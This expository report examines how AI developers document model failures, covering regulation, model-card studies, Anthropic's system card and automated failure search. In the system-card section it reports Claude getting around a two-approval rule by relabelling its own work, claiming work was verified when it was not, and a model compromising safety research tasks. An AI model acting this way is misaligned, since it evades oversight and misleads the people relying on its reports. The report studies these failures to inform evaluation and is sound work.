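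The developer must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection prevents the developer from choosing flattering examples, but five samples can miss failures. If a model fails in 6% of trials, the chance that five random samples include at least one failure is 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 27%. The AI Office can request more samples, and the developer must always include any that materially change the understanding of a risk.

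All of this concerns dangers on the scale of an attack with biological weapons or a loss of human control over AI. An invented citation would almost certainly not qualify, so a developer could write a thorough report without mentioning the failure in *Mata*. The report goes to the AI Office, and the developer may withhold it from the public.

### Two American approaches

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates AI in medical devices one product at a time. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that manufacturers explain a device's known limitations in its labelling, and it includes a sample model card. FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, but a company that ignores it can expect more questions during review. A device manufacturer has an easier job than a chatbot developer. A program that marks possible tumours in one kind of scan has a limited set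 of inputs, and its developer can test many of the conditions that matter, such as the type of scanner.

California took the opposite approach, regulating the most powerful general models whatever their use. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*). As enacted in September 2025, SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as its languages, intended uses and restrictions on use.

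Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. These summaries are public, unlike the EU's reports, but they leave out nearly everything that goes wrong for ordinary users.

### Model cards in open repositories

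Article 53 exempts most freely available open-source models from its documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk, so model cards on Hugging Face largely show what developers write voluntarily.

For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected every card on the site in July 2024. Of 765,973 models, 461,181 had a card, and a search for headings on topics such as risks, limitations, bias and misuse found relevant sections in 64,116 (14%). About 85% of those sections contained nothing of substance, including 52,983 where the developer had left the site's template text unchanged. The remaining 9,668 cards, about 2% of all cards, described at least some risks.

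Many of those cards were copies, and removing duplicates left 2,672 with unique text about risks. The copying may occur because developers often make a new model by training an existing one a little further, and reuse the original card. But further training can remove an old failure or introduce a new one, so a description that was accurate for the original model may be wrong for the new one.

The unique descriptions varied widely in quality. Some could apply to almost any model, such as "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion". Others named the conditions that caused trouble, including particular dialects, distortions from JPEG compression, and texts longer than 128 tokens. Naming the conditions is especially important for out-of-distribution inputs. A warning that a model "underperforms on out-of-distribution data" gives the reader almost no information because it doesn't specify which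 data, whereas a user can act on a warning about JPEG images.

Rao and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to extract and classify the risks. It agreed with human annotators on 90% of a sample of 50 cards when extracting them and on 84% of a sample of 50 risks when classifying them, and the researchers then reviewed its output by hand. They compared the result with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database:

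| Category | Share of risks that developers mentioned | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Lack of capability, safety failures | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

They conclude that developers overlook malicious use, especially fraud. The numbers show that cards are a poor guide to how AI hurts people, but they are weaker evidence that developers misjudge how their models fail. In one of the incidents, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat Canadian immigrants out of thousands of dollars. The software presumably produced what the criminals wanted, so a list of its failure modes would rightly leave out the scam. One card did list "outputs realistic faces" among the risks of a text-to-video model, although most of its users want realistic faces.

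The two columns also count different things. The developers' column includes duplicates, so a paragraph about bias that thousands of people copied from one popular model counts thousands of times. The incidents come from news reports, which are more likely to cover a fake video of a politician than a model that misreads a dialect.

Voluntary reporting does not seem to have improved as the site grew. Rao's team applied the same search to the 32,111 cards from 2022 that Liang and colleagues had studied, and found risk sections in 17.3% of them, compared with 14% two years later. The average length of the unique sections fell from 883 characters to 760, which is about one paragraph to cover all of a model's risks.

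*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards for better-known models of various types. More than 90% described the model's architecture and about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, but the cards that mentioned limitations rarely discussed them in depth. The cards were also hard to compare because they used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. Someone searching for "limitations" could easily miss them under another heading.

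Mamirov and colleagues then built an automated scorer, in which three language models vote on whether a model's public documentation covers a topic in detail, merely mentions it or omits it. They ran it on 50 models, each of which could earn up to 4 points for information about hallucinations. The models lost 124 of the 200 available points on that topic, and 148 of 200 for information about deceptive behaviour. This is a cheap way to find gaps, at less than $3 for all 50 models. But the scorer rewards detail and can't check whether it is true, so a precise but wrong failure rate would score better than an admission that nobody had measured it.

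Chae and colleagues studied the 500 most downloaded models as of January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 75% had fields about safety. But the safety sections often relied on disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content" and left out how the model had been tested, what failures had been seen, and what kinds of attack made it less safe. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related terms a card contained. The developer mattered much more, with Meta's and Google's cards using many such terms and those for Alibaba's Qwen models using few.

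The rise from 14% to 75% is not evidence of progress. The lower figure covers hundreds of thousands of uploads, many of them experiments that hardly anyone uses, while the higher one covers the site's most popular models. The researchers also searched for different things. Both studies nevertheless found that developers name a type of harm but leave out the conditions and the evidence.

Chae's team proposes a separate "safety card" that would list the models a new model descends from, including any whose outputs it was trained on. This would help with the copying problem, because an integrator could look up a parent model's known failures and test whether the new model has inherited them, which takes less work than searching for failures from scratch.

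### Anthropic's failure patterns from everyday use

The major laboratories publish far more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, has more than 300 pages, whereas Mitchell and colleagues had imagined a model card of one or two. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of one model. Mythos 5 was for a small number of vetted partners, and Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, was for everyone else.

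Those safeguards make it harder to describe how Fable 5 fails. When they detected a sensitive subject such as cybersecurity, Anthropic's apps passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. A Fable 5 user could therefore encounter failures from either model, or errors in the software that chose between them.

One section of the card describes mistakes in everyday work. Anthropic sampled 886 "day-to-day uses" of a nearly final version of the model, and used Claude to search the transcripts for clear problems and for errors that a competent employee wouldn't make. It grouped the problems into clusters and chose five examples, which it labelled with six recurring patterns:

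- Safeguard circumvention: treating a safety mechanism's refusal as an obstacle to get around.
- Fabrication: inventing important details that the model never observed.
- Skipped cheap verification: stating a guess as fact when checking it would be easy.
- Reckless action: doing something consequential on the basis of unverified or invented information.
- Correction fails: repeating an error despite a correction in the user's feedback or the model's own notes.
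- Instruction following: ignoring or forgetting an important instruction.

The examples are much more informative than a general warning. In one, an employee asked Claude to help merge a change into Anthropic's shared code. The rules required two approvals because an AI agent had written the change. Claude had earlier saved a note telling itself to label such work as the employee's, so that it would need only one approval. It tried to apply that label until a permission check stopped it. A manager who reads this learns that an approval rule may need technical enforcement, since the model may look for a way around it.

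The counts are harder to use because they are for the clusters, not the six patterns. The clusters contain 41 cases of stating an unverified guess as fact, 16 of reporting work as done or verified when it wasn't, 9 of working around a block, 4 of ignoring an instruction and 3 of inventing key details. This section defines the pattern "correction fails", but none of the five examples has that label, and there is no count for it.

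The section comes close to a full entry with its cluster of 16. In the cluster's example, an employee asked Claude to rebuild a revenue report after some changes. Claude ran several checks without running the report, then announced that the report was "verified end-to-end". The employee ran it and immediately got an error.

| Field | What the section provides |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | Clear: reports work as done or verified when it isn't |
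| Configuration | Partial: a nearly final version in internal use, without the system prompt or settings |
| Triggering conditions | One example, with no general conditions |
| Observed behaviour | Good: excerpts from the conversation, and what Claude should have done |
| Boundary | None |
| Failure rate | 16 of 886 uses, or 1.8%, with no interval; the 95% Wilson interval would be 1.1% to 2.9% |
| Severity | No rating |
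| Silent? | Not stated; in the example, nothing looked wrong until the employee ran the report |
| Suspected cause | None; "skipped cheap verification" describes the behaviour |
| Mitigation and what remains | No measure with a repeated test |
| Source of evidence | Anthropic's own staff and transcripts, with Claude finding the problems; readers see short excerpts |
| Date and validity | A date, but no list of changes that would make the finding obsolete |
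| Not tested | Not listed, though Anthropic explains that the examples focus on engineering |

The most serious gap for users is probably that the section doesn't say when Claude tends to skip necessary tests. In many of the other 870 uses, Claude presumably ran the necessary test or didn't need one. If it skips tests mainly at the end of long sessions, or when a test is slow, users who knew this could concentrate their checking there.

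The 1.8% is also a share of all uses, including those in which Claude never had occasion to report that work was complete, so the rate among uses with such a report must be higher unless every use contained one. The uses also differed greatly in length. One of the other examples had at least 482 turns, which gave Claude many more chances to go wrong than a brief request would. The section reports no comparison between Claude's judgements and those of human reviewers, which Arawjo recommends when one model marks another. Because the search was for clear problems, the true number is more likely to be above 16 than below it, although Claude could also have flagged some innocent cases.

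Anthropic wrote the section to support a judgement about danger, not to guide users. Under its safety policy, a model that could replace the company's researchers would cross a risk threshold, and the examples are evidence that Mythos 5 could not replace them. The card's assessment of biological weapons risk uses failures in the same way. It reports that the model tends to accept whatever framing a user supplies and to carry out plans containing flaws it has already detected. This warning is valuable to any scientist, but the card lists it among the reasons for thinking that the model falls short of a weapons threshold.

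This arrangement affects which failures readers hear about. A laboratory that wants to show its model is not too capable has a reason to publish striking mistakes in research and engineering, but no similar reason to publish mistakes in tax advice or translation. The card also describes tests of whether the model summarises its code honestly and whether it reports flawed results uncritically. These begin more than a hundred pages after the revenue report, so a reader who wants a complete picture of false reports of success has to piece it together from several places.

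### How the laboratories' cards compare

Laboratories have not agreed on a set of failures that they all report, so comparisons of their documentation mostly concern which subjects it covers. Mamirov and colleagues compared documentation from late 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 documentation had the most extensive safety evaluations, including tests for deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and attacks by several outside organisations. Google's Gemini 3 documentation also included sections on training data, architecture and sustainability. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 documentation covered whole systems in the most detail, including the risks of agents and investigations of models that cheat to get a good score.

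*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a newer comparison by researchers at Simula, a Norwegian institute. They compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic gave more information than the other two companies about how its model compared with competitors and whether test questions had leaked into the training data. But outsiders couldn't reproduce several of Anthropic's best benchmark results, because these depended on private test methods, very large computing budgets or settings that customers couldn't use. The researchers found similar practices across the industry.

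The sharpest criticism from Simula's researchers is that Anthropic reported declines quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. One example they cite from the card is a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. They found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

The sevenfold increase is a good reason for concern, but readers can't tell from it how often the failure happens. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and a rise from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold. Readers need both rates, especially when a developer uses the same model for safety research.

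The criticism seems too strong for another of the declines, the handling of suicide and self-harm. Anthropic discloses "some regressions" there in its executive summary and says that changes to the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat product, largely fixed them. But an integrator could easily miss that the fix may not come with the model, because a company that builds a counselling app on the same model writes its own system prompt.

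Prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, is a harder case. Simula reports that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking these attacks. Anthropic reports in its summary the best result so far on an outside prompt injection benchmark, run by the security company Gray Swan, and overall safety broadly comparable to that of two earlier models. Both accounts could be accurate, since a model can improve on one set of attacks and get worse on another. A company choosing a model for an email assistant would need to know how often attacks through email succeed, and a general claim of improvement or decline would be of little use to it.

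Long cards have the advantage of leaving room for unfavourable results. Simula's researchers could criticise Anthropic's emphasis because the card included those results, which they could not have done with a two-page summary containing only the headline. Even 300 pages may be too few for a safety researcher. Long cards can also include transcripts, test settings and the opinions of outside testers, which let readers judge whether an output was really a failure.

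An integrator with a week to choose a model needs to compare the candidates. Laboratories make different decisions about which tests to run, which examples to print and which results to put in the summary, so even two long cards may have no measurements in common. Anthropic selected its five examples partly for their severity and partly for how easy they were to understand. That is a sensible way to teach readers what can go wrong, but the examples can't be used to estimate whether Claude makes such mistakes more often than a rival does.

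Mamirov and colleagues propose a common core of 20 to 30 software-readable fields, including known risk areas and the exact names of benchmarks. Laboratories could still publish long cards. A shared format would solve the problem of the 947 headings, and an integrator could compare dozens of models in an afternoon.

Standard fields don't guarantee useful answers. Hugging Face supplied a template with a section for risks, but 52,983 cards had nothing in that section. The EU's form is also standardised, and a developer can complete every field without describing a failure. A common format would have to require specific details, such as the number of trials, the conditions and the configuration, and treat "may produce inaccurate information" as an incomplete answer.

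## How are individual failures turned into descriptions that help users?

Anthropic's 16 false reports of success came from 16 separate conversations, which Claude had to find among 886. Someone then had to group them and describe what they had in common. The search may miss failures, the grouping may join errors that have little in common, and the description may cover cases that the model handles well. Even a correct description won't help readers who can't recognise the situation it describes, or who have no better option when they do.

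Researchers first automated this work for image classifiers, programs that assign labels to pictures. Their methods look for "slices", groups of similar images on which a classifier makes unusually many errors. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) compared such methods on 1,235 test problems, each with a known slice to find. The paper's own method found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It was the first to describe slices in words, and it gave a slice's exact name in 35% of the problems.

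### How ProbeLLM searches for failures

Developers can search a fixed collection of pictures for an image classifier's failures. Because people can ask a language model almost anything, Huang and colleagues' system, ProbeLLM, generates its own test questions. It starts with a benchmark, a standard set of questions such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. It asks the model under test, the target, these questions until it has collected several failures. A second language model, GPT-5.2 in the main experiments, then writes new questions that build on those failures.

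ProbeLLM arranges its questions in a tree, where each new question branches off an earlier one, and it extends the tree in two ways. In broad exploration, it sorts the existing questions by topic, picks a representative of each topic, and tells the question writer to try something different. In local refinement, the writer keeps the topic of one question and changes details such as a name. A tester who used only exploration might end up with fifty unrelated mistakes and no pattern, while one who used only refinement might find fifty versions of the same mistake.

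To decide which branch to extend, ProbeLLM gives each question v that branches off a question u a score:

score(v) = E(v)/N(v) + β√(ln N(u)/N(v))

N(v) is the number of questions already generated on the branch that starts at v, E(v) is the number of those questions the target failed, and β is a constant. The first term favours branches that have produced many failures, and the second favours branches with few questions so far.

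Suppose β is 0.5 and N(u) is 20. Branch A has produced 6 failures in 10 questions, so it scores 0.60 + 0.27 = 0.87. Branch B has produced 1 failure in 2, so it scores 0.50 + 0.61 = 1.11, and the search tries B next. If B then produces few failures, its score drops and the search returns to A. The search uses the same rule to choose between exploration and refinement.

ProbeLLM needs a reference answer for every question. The question writer can search the web and run Python code to work one out, and GPT-5.2 then judges whether the target's answer agrees with it. This restricts ProbeLLM to questions with a definite answer. It could look for invented court decisions, because a decision either exists or doesn't, but it is not yet suited to finding legal advice that is merely unwise.

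Five annotators with computer science backgrounds checked a sample of this work. They agreed with all of GPT-5.2's judgements about whether an answer matched the reference, but accepted only about 94% of the reference answers as correct. When the reference is wrong and the target model is right, ProbeLLM records a false failure, and its scoring rule then makes it more likely to search the same branch again. The share of false failures could therefore be larger than the share of wrong references.

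The search cost less than 10 cents per question on average in every setting that Huang and colleagues report, so a full search of 500 questions would cost less than $50. A developer could easily afford to repeat it for each new version of a model.

### How ProbeLLM groups failures and puts them into words

ProbeLLM groups failures by both the question and the error, because grouping by question alone would put all the chemistry mistakes together, whatever had gone wrong in each. GPT-5.2 first compares each wrong answer with the reference answer and describes the error. Another program converts the question and the error description together into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A clustering program then looks for dense groups of embeddings and sets aside failures that don't fit into one.

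It sets aside a large share of the failures, from 32% for Grok-4.1-fast to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some may be one-off slips, and others may be early examples of a pattern that the search didn't pursue. Readers who see only the finished descriptions could easily assume that these cover all the failures found, so a developer should also publish the share set aside.

A language model describes each pattern after seeing a few typical failures from the middle of the group and some from its edge. Each edge failure is paired with the most similar question that the target model answered correctly, which helps show where the failure stops. For example, if the target model miscounts days in leap years, typical failures might suggest the description "makes mistakes with dates". A failed question about February 2028 next to a correct answer about February 2027 would point to leap years.

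There is some evidence that a language model describes a set of photographs more precisely when it can compare them with others. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, asked a language model to describe a set of pictures that all contained apples. It answered "fruit" when it saw only that set, but "apple" when it also saw pictures from outside the set and revised its description several times.

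In one of ProbeLLM's published descriptions, the model is asked for a library database that avoids storing the same fact twice. It creates a separate table of authors but also leaves an author column in the table of books. A programmer who reads this knows what to check. The description attributes the error to copying common templates without verifying the rules, but ProbeLLM doesn't test causes. The description also gives no failure rate and, despite the contrast with successes, doesn't state when the failure no longer occurs.

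*TRUE* (2026), a framework for explaining how language models reason, includes a test of whether a suspected pattern affects the answers. The software adds the suspected difficulty to problems the model solved and removes or simplifies it in problems the model failed. If accuracy falls in the first set and rises in the second, the pattern is probably more than a coincidence among the collected failures.

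### Why 47% is not a failure rate in ordinary use

Grok-4.1-fast failed 47% of the questions in the search that started from MMLU. The search began with questions that Grok had already failed, wrote variations on them, and returned most often to the branches where Grok kept failing. The 47% therefore doesn't measure how often Grok fails exam questions in general, or questions from its users. On four of the five benchmarks, the failure rate rose as the search went deeper into the tree.

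The figure also depends on which model writes the questions. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash in searches that started from MMLU:

| Question writer | Share of questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash failed |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% |

Gemini was the same in all three searches. Huang and colleagues take the higher rates with Llama as a sign that it exposes more severe failures, but Llama 3.3 is the weakest of the three writers and may have got more of its own reference answers wrong.

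A better search likewise finds more failures in an unchanged model. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, to train a questioner to find mistakes in models that answer questions about images. The questioner found 126 failures, while the best alternative method found 109, and its questions became more complex as training went on.

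To learn how often a pattern affects users, a developer needs a random sample of real requests that fit the description, like the one in Casewright's entry, and needs to know how common such requests are. If 2% of requests fit the pattern and the model fails on 30% of those, these failures affect 0.6% of all requests. ProbeLLM can help developers choose which patterns to measure.

### Are the descriptions correct?

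The five annotators rated ProbeLLM's descriptions 4.3 to 4.5 out of 5 on average for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness. But they compared each description only with failures from the group it described, so the ratings mainly show that the descriptions were good summaries. A description could still be wrong about the model's behaviour on new inputs. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues examined this possibility in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023).

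Researchers showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 photographs and asked them to describe where an image model had trouble detecting an object. For one set, the students agreed that the model missed broccoli on pizza. The researchers then gathered new photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on the new photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its average for that object.

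Of the 136 testable descriptions, 51% were correct. The rate was 35% when students had seen a random selection of the model's errors, 49% with sets chosen by a method called PlaneSpot, and 73% with sets chosen by Domino. Only the difference between Domino and the random selection was statistically significant.

Descriptions that fitted their own set of photographs well were no more likely to be correct. Of those that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the two methods. This is probably because both methods select images on which the model failed. If they selected 20 snowy street scenes in which the model missed a stop sign, "fails in snow" would fit all of them, even if the model handled hundreds of other snowy scenes correctly.

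ProbeLLM's descriptions could mislead in the same way, although comparing failures with successes should reduce the risk. The safest course is to test each description on new inputs before publishing it.

The description also depends on who writes it. Three students described each set that PlaneSpot and Domino had chosen, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the sets and all different for 30%. When descriptions differ, a developer could test each one and keep the one that best predicts new failures.

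### Coverage and error ratio

A correct description may still be too trivial to publish. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for choosing which patterns to teach. Let W be the set of test questions that a model answered wrongly, C the set it answered correctly, and G the set of questions that fit a pattern. Then

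coverage = |G ∩ W| / |W|

error ratio = |G ∩ W| / |G ∩ C|

where |G ∩ W| is the number of questions that fit the pattern and that the model got wrong. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that the pattern accounts for. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers for each correct one among the questions that fit. An error ratio of r is equivalent to a failure rate of r/(1 + r), so a ratio of 0.5 means that the model fails one time in three.

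Suppose a model answers 1,000 school mathematics problems and gets 200 wrong. A tester considers three overlapping patterns:

| Pattern | Wrong | Correct | Coverage | Error ratio | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 150 | 350 | 75% | 0.43 | 30% |
| Adding fractions | 40 | 40 | 20% | 1.0 | 50% |
| Adding three mixed numbers with different denominators | 4 | 1 | 2% | 4.0 | 80% |

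A student who stopped using the model for word problems would avoid 150 errors but lose 350 correct answers. The warning about mixed numbers is the most reliable, but it would prevent only four errors. The warning about fractions is probably the best to teach first.

Stringham and colleagues used these measures to investigate why teaching people a language model's failure patterns had earlier failed to improve their answers. They first checked whether there had been any patterns worth teaching. They used the labels in two existing datasets, MathCAMPS and part of MMLU, and set a minimum error ratio of 0.5. MathCAMPS sorts 4,900 problems by 49 school curriculum standards, and the MMLU portion is sorted by subject.

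In MathCAMPS, one standard qualified as a failure pattern for GPT-4o, accounting for 11.2% of its errors. Five qualified for GPT-3.5 Turbo, accounting for 37.6%. Claude 3 Opus had four, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku had seven each. In MMLU, two health subjects qualified for GPT-3.5 Turbo, accounting for 36.7% of its errors in health. All five mathematics subjects qualified, so the only lesson was to avoid GPT-3.5 Turbo for mathematics. GPT-4o's single pattern left nearly 89% of its errors unexplained, though other patterns might have explained some of them, since the test covered only groups that already had a label.

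The error ratio has no finite value when a model gets every question in a group wrong, because the denominator is zero. Stringham and colleagues excluded one curriculum standard with 0% accuracy as an outlier, although it is the failure users would most want to know about. An ordinary failure rate avoids this problem, since it would be 100% for that standard.

Neither measure accounts for severity. In the invented Casewright entry, the model cited nonexistent decisions in 36 of 600 answers, an error ratio of 36/564, or about 0.06. A minimum ratio of 0.5 would exclude this pattern, although a single such citation can get a lawyer fined. Stringham and colleagues recognise that the right threshold depends on the stakes, and suggest that even one failure in four might justify a warning in medical diagnosis.

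### Can software recover the known patterns?

They next tested whether four automated methods could rediscover these patterns from the model's answers. A language model, o3-mini, rated how closely the best generated description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Its ratings of the simplest method's outputs were close to a human judge's. The table shows average ratings across seven combinations of model and dataset, or six for the last method.

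| Method | How it works | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | GPT-4o reads all the questions the model got wrong and describes what they share | 3.6 | 2.9 to 4.5 |
| D5 | GPT-4o compares wrongly and correctly answered questions | 3.0 | 2.4 to 3.4 |
| IntegrAI | Software clusters embeddings, and GPT-4o describes each cluster by contrast with other questions | 2.9 | 2.4 to 3.1 |
| Mapper graphs | Software merges overlapping clusters with many errors, and GPT-4o describes them | 3.2 | 1.7 to 4.5 |

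Stringham and colleagues consider a description detailed enough to teach if it is rated 4, whereas one rated 3 often leaves out something important and may mislead. The direct method's descriptions averaged above 4 in only one of the seven combinations. Its description for abstract algebra mentioned field extensions, eigenvectors and cyclic groups. The description from IntegrAI, which Mozannar and colleagues had used in the disappointing study, was "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which would cover much of mathematics.

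The direct method did best, which is surprising because D5 and IntegrAI contrast failures with other cases, much as ProbeLLM does. This makes the advantage of contrast less certain than the apple example suggests, though the methods differ in too many other ways for the result to show that contrast is useless.

The test also rewards descriptions of topics, because its known patterns are school standards and exam subjects. But Huang and colleagues want descriptions of how the model fails. A description such as "drops a minus sign when moving a term across an equation" might be correct and still get a low rating because it doesn't name a topic.

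When users are deciding whether to ask a model a question, they know the topic but not what mistake the model will make, so it helps to know which topics it fails on. Once they have an answer, knowing the likely mistake helps them decide what to check.

### Do descriptions change what people do?

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that few people would know what 85% accuracy on the MMLU benchmark means for them, and that a plain report of expected behaviour might help them more. Several experiments have tested whether such reports work.

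In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw a simulated AI's answers, and some also saw a description of the AI's behavior whenever an item belonged to a group on which it did badly. Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right on 95% of the 20 ordinary items, but on only 40% of the five items in one of the groups it did badly on and 20% of the five in the other.

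People with the AI and the descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone at spotting fake reviews and identifying birds, but not at classifying satellite images. Overall, they were not significantly more accurate than people who had only the AI. The descriptions helped most clearly with two similar woodpeckers, where people who saw only the AI's answers tended to accept its mistakes. People who also saw the description corrected more of them.

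In the reviews task, the descriptions didn't improve people's accuracy on the difficult items. People learned that the AI was right only 20% of the time on reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Since each review was either genuine or fake, they could have reversed the AI's answer and been right 80% of the time, but apparently few did. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the description wasn't actionable enough because people didn't know whether to override the AI. Telling them to choose the opposite answer would have been better than giving only an accuracy figure.

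The descriptions also seemed to make people rely on the AI more for ordinary items, perhaps because its errors now looked predictable. This helped in the experiment because the AI was usually right on those items, but it could do harm if a developer documented some failure modes and missed others. Ratings of trust and helpfulness didn't change significantly, so asking people whether they trusted the AI would not have revealed the differences in how they used it.

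Mozannar and colleagues taught people where an AI did better or worse than humans, then measured their accuracy when working with the AI. When the task was to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs, teaching raised accuracy from 77.2% to 82.6%. On MMLU questions with help from GPT-3.5 Turbo, it made no difference (75.0% without teaching and 74.4% with it). Stringham and colleagues set out to explain this result. Everyone in the experiment had already read a card with the AI's overall accuracy and its results on some subgroups, so the experiment tested only whether teaching helped beyond the card.

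Part of the explanation may be that people had no good alternative to the AI's answers on MMLU. They were about as accurate as the AI at spotting traffic lights, so they could take over when it was likely to be wrong. On MMLU, people working alone scored 52.8%, against 72.9% for the AI. If the AI gets 45% of statistics questions right and a person would get 35%, someone who learns to distrust the AI and answers alone will do worse, even though the warning was accurate.

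Stringham and colleagues therefore measured whether people could predict when the AI would fail. Twenty people decided whether they would use the AI for each of 20 MMLU questions. They then studied the descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses that IntegrAI had generated for the earlier experiment, and went through the questions again. Eighteen of the 20 improved, and the average improvement was large and statistically significant (p = 0.0009). People without graduate training in computer science improved by an average of 20 percentage points, and the others by 11.

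This result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The study had no comparison group that repeated the questions without the teaching. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends, because the researchers trusted the answers of only two of the six crowdworkers in a pilot. Five of the 20 questions matched none of the descriptions, and the correct response was to recognise this. Participants could hardly do so before reading the descriptions, and their accuracy on these questions rose from 0% to 63%. That increase alone would add about 16 points to the average score, so it may account for much of the improvement.

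The results by subject are more useful to someone writing an entry. Accuracy rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics, which the descriptions clearly covered, but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios, which they didn't mention. Participants had read that the AI was good at questions related to sociology and seem to have assumed that this included moral scenarios, where it was weak. Accuracy also fell for machine learning and statistics, which the descriptions didn't mention either. Participants may have counted these as quantitative questions, which the descriptions listed as a weakness.

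In the bird experiment, people didn't have to do this matching because the warning appeared next to the relevant picture. An integrator's software could likewise detect the conditions and display the warning when they occur. But this doesn't ensure that people will benefit from the warning. When Mozannar and colleagues displayed advice beside MMLU questions without teaching people first, accuracy was 69.8%, which was lower than with no advice, although the difference was not statistically significant.

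*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes descriptions of where an AI is accurate from cues attached to a particular output, such as disclaimers or highlighting. Knowing about a failure can also help people when they write a request. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, by Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), 60 people worked alone to rank items for survival, then consulted an AI assistant. They did this both before and after training in prompt writing, which for some focused on sycophancy.

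The training made the assistant less likely to repeat a participant's incorrect ranking, which improved its advice. But earlier errors in the conversation still affected its answers. An entry on sycophancy could therefore advise users to ask for the model's opinion before giving their own, but it should also warn that this won't remove the problem.

### Broad enough to matter, narrow enough to act on

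Cabrera and colleagues recommend that descriptions be actionable, simple and significant. These aims conflict. A broad pattern such as "word problems" is simple and accounts for many errors, but a user who acts on it gives up many correct answers. A narrow pattern gives clearer guidance but rarely applies, so a user would have to remember dozens to avoid most errors.

Automated searches tend to produce narrow patterns. For DeepSeek-V3.2, failures on existing benchmarks formed four groups averaging 30 cases each, while those found by ProbeLLM formed ten groups averaging 11. The patterns may also get narrower as models improve. ProbeLLM found 16 groups of failures for GPT-3.5 Turbo and five for GPT-5.2, one of which concerned a specialised calculation in a type of spectroscopy. Chemists who do that calculation should know about the failure, but most users would gain nothing from reading about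 it.

A developer can therefore give different readers different levels of detail. An integrator can use a hundred narrow patterns, because software can check each request against all of them. Someone using a chat window might remember three or four, so those should be the ones that have the most serious consequences or apply to the largest share of that person's likely requests.

A developer can divide failure patterns by what users should do about them, just as Hicks sorts legal errors by how to catch them. If a model makes mistakes adding, subtracting and multiplying fractions, and the advice in each case is to use a calculator, one entry on fractions is enough.

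The confusion over moral scenarios suggests that a description should also mention tasks that seem to fit it but don't. For example, "good at sociology" could become "good at questions about sociological theories and findings, but not at judging whether an action is wrong". The longer version is a little harder to remember, but it would have warned participants against the mistake many of them made. ProbeLLM already collects pairs of similar questions with different outcomes, so a developer could include one or two pairs in each entry.

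## What does "out-of-distribution" mean for a large language model?

The term "out-of-distribution" comes from research on models whose training data people could examine. For example, a bank that trained a classifier to predict whether loan applicants will repay still has the old applications, so it can check whether a new one resembles them. For most large language models, outsiders can't make that comparison, and developers can make it only roughly.

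### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Let x be a loan application and y its outcome, either repayment or default. The distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of the two, and it splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y∣x) = p(y) p(x∣y)

Here p(y∣x) is the probability of an outcome for a given application, and p(x∣y) is the probability of an application among people with a given outcome. A distribution shift is a difference in p(x, y) between training and use, and researchers classify it by which factor changes.

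| Type of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x), the mix of inputs | p(y∣x) | Wages rise, so more applicants have high incomes, but people with a given income repay as often as before |
| Label shift, or prior probability shift | p(y), the mix of outcomes | p(x∣y) | Defaults become more common, but defaulters' applications look the same as before |
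| Concept shift | p(y∣x), the right answer for a given input | Possibly p(x) | The bank changes its loan policy, so the same applicant becomes more likely to repay |

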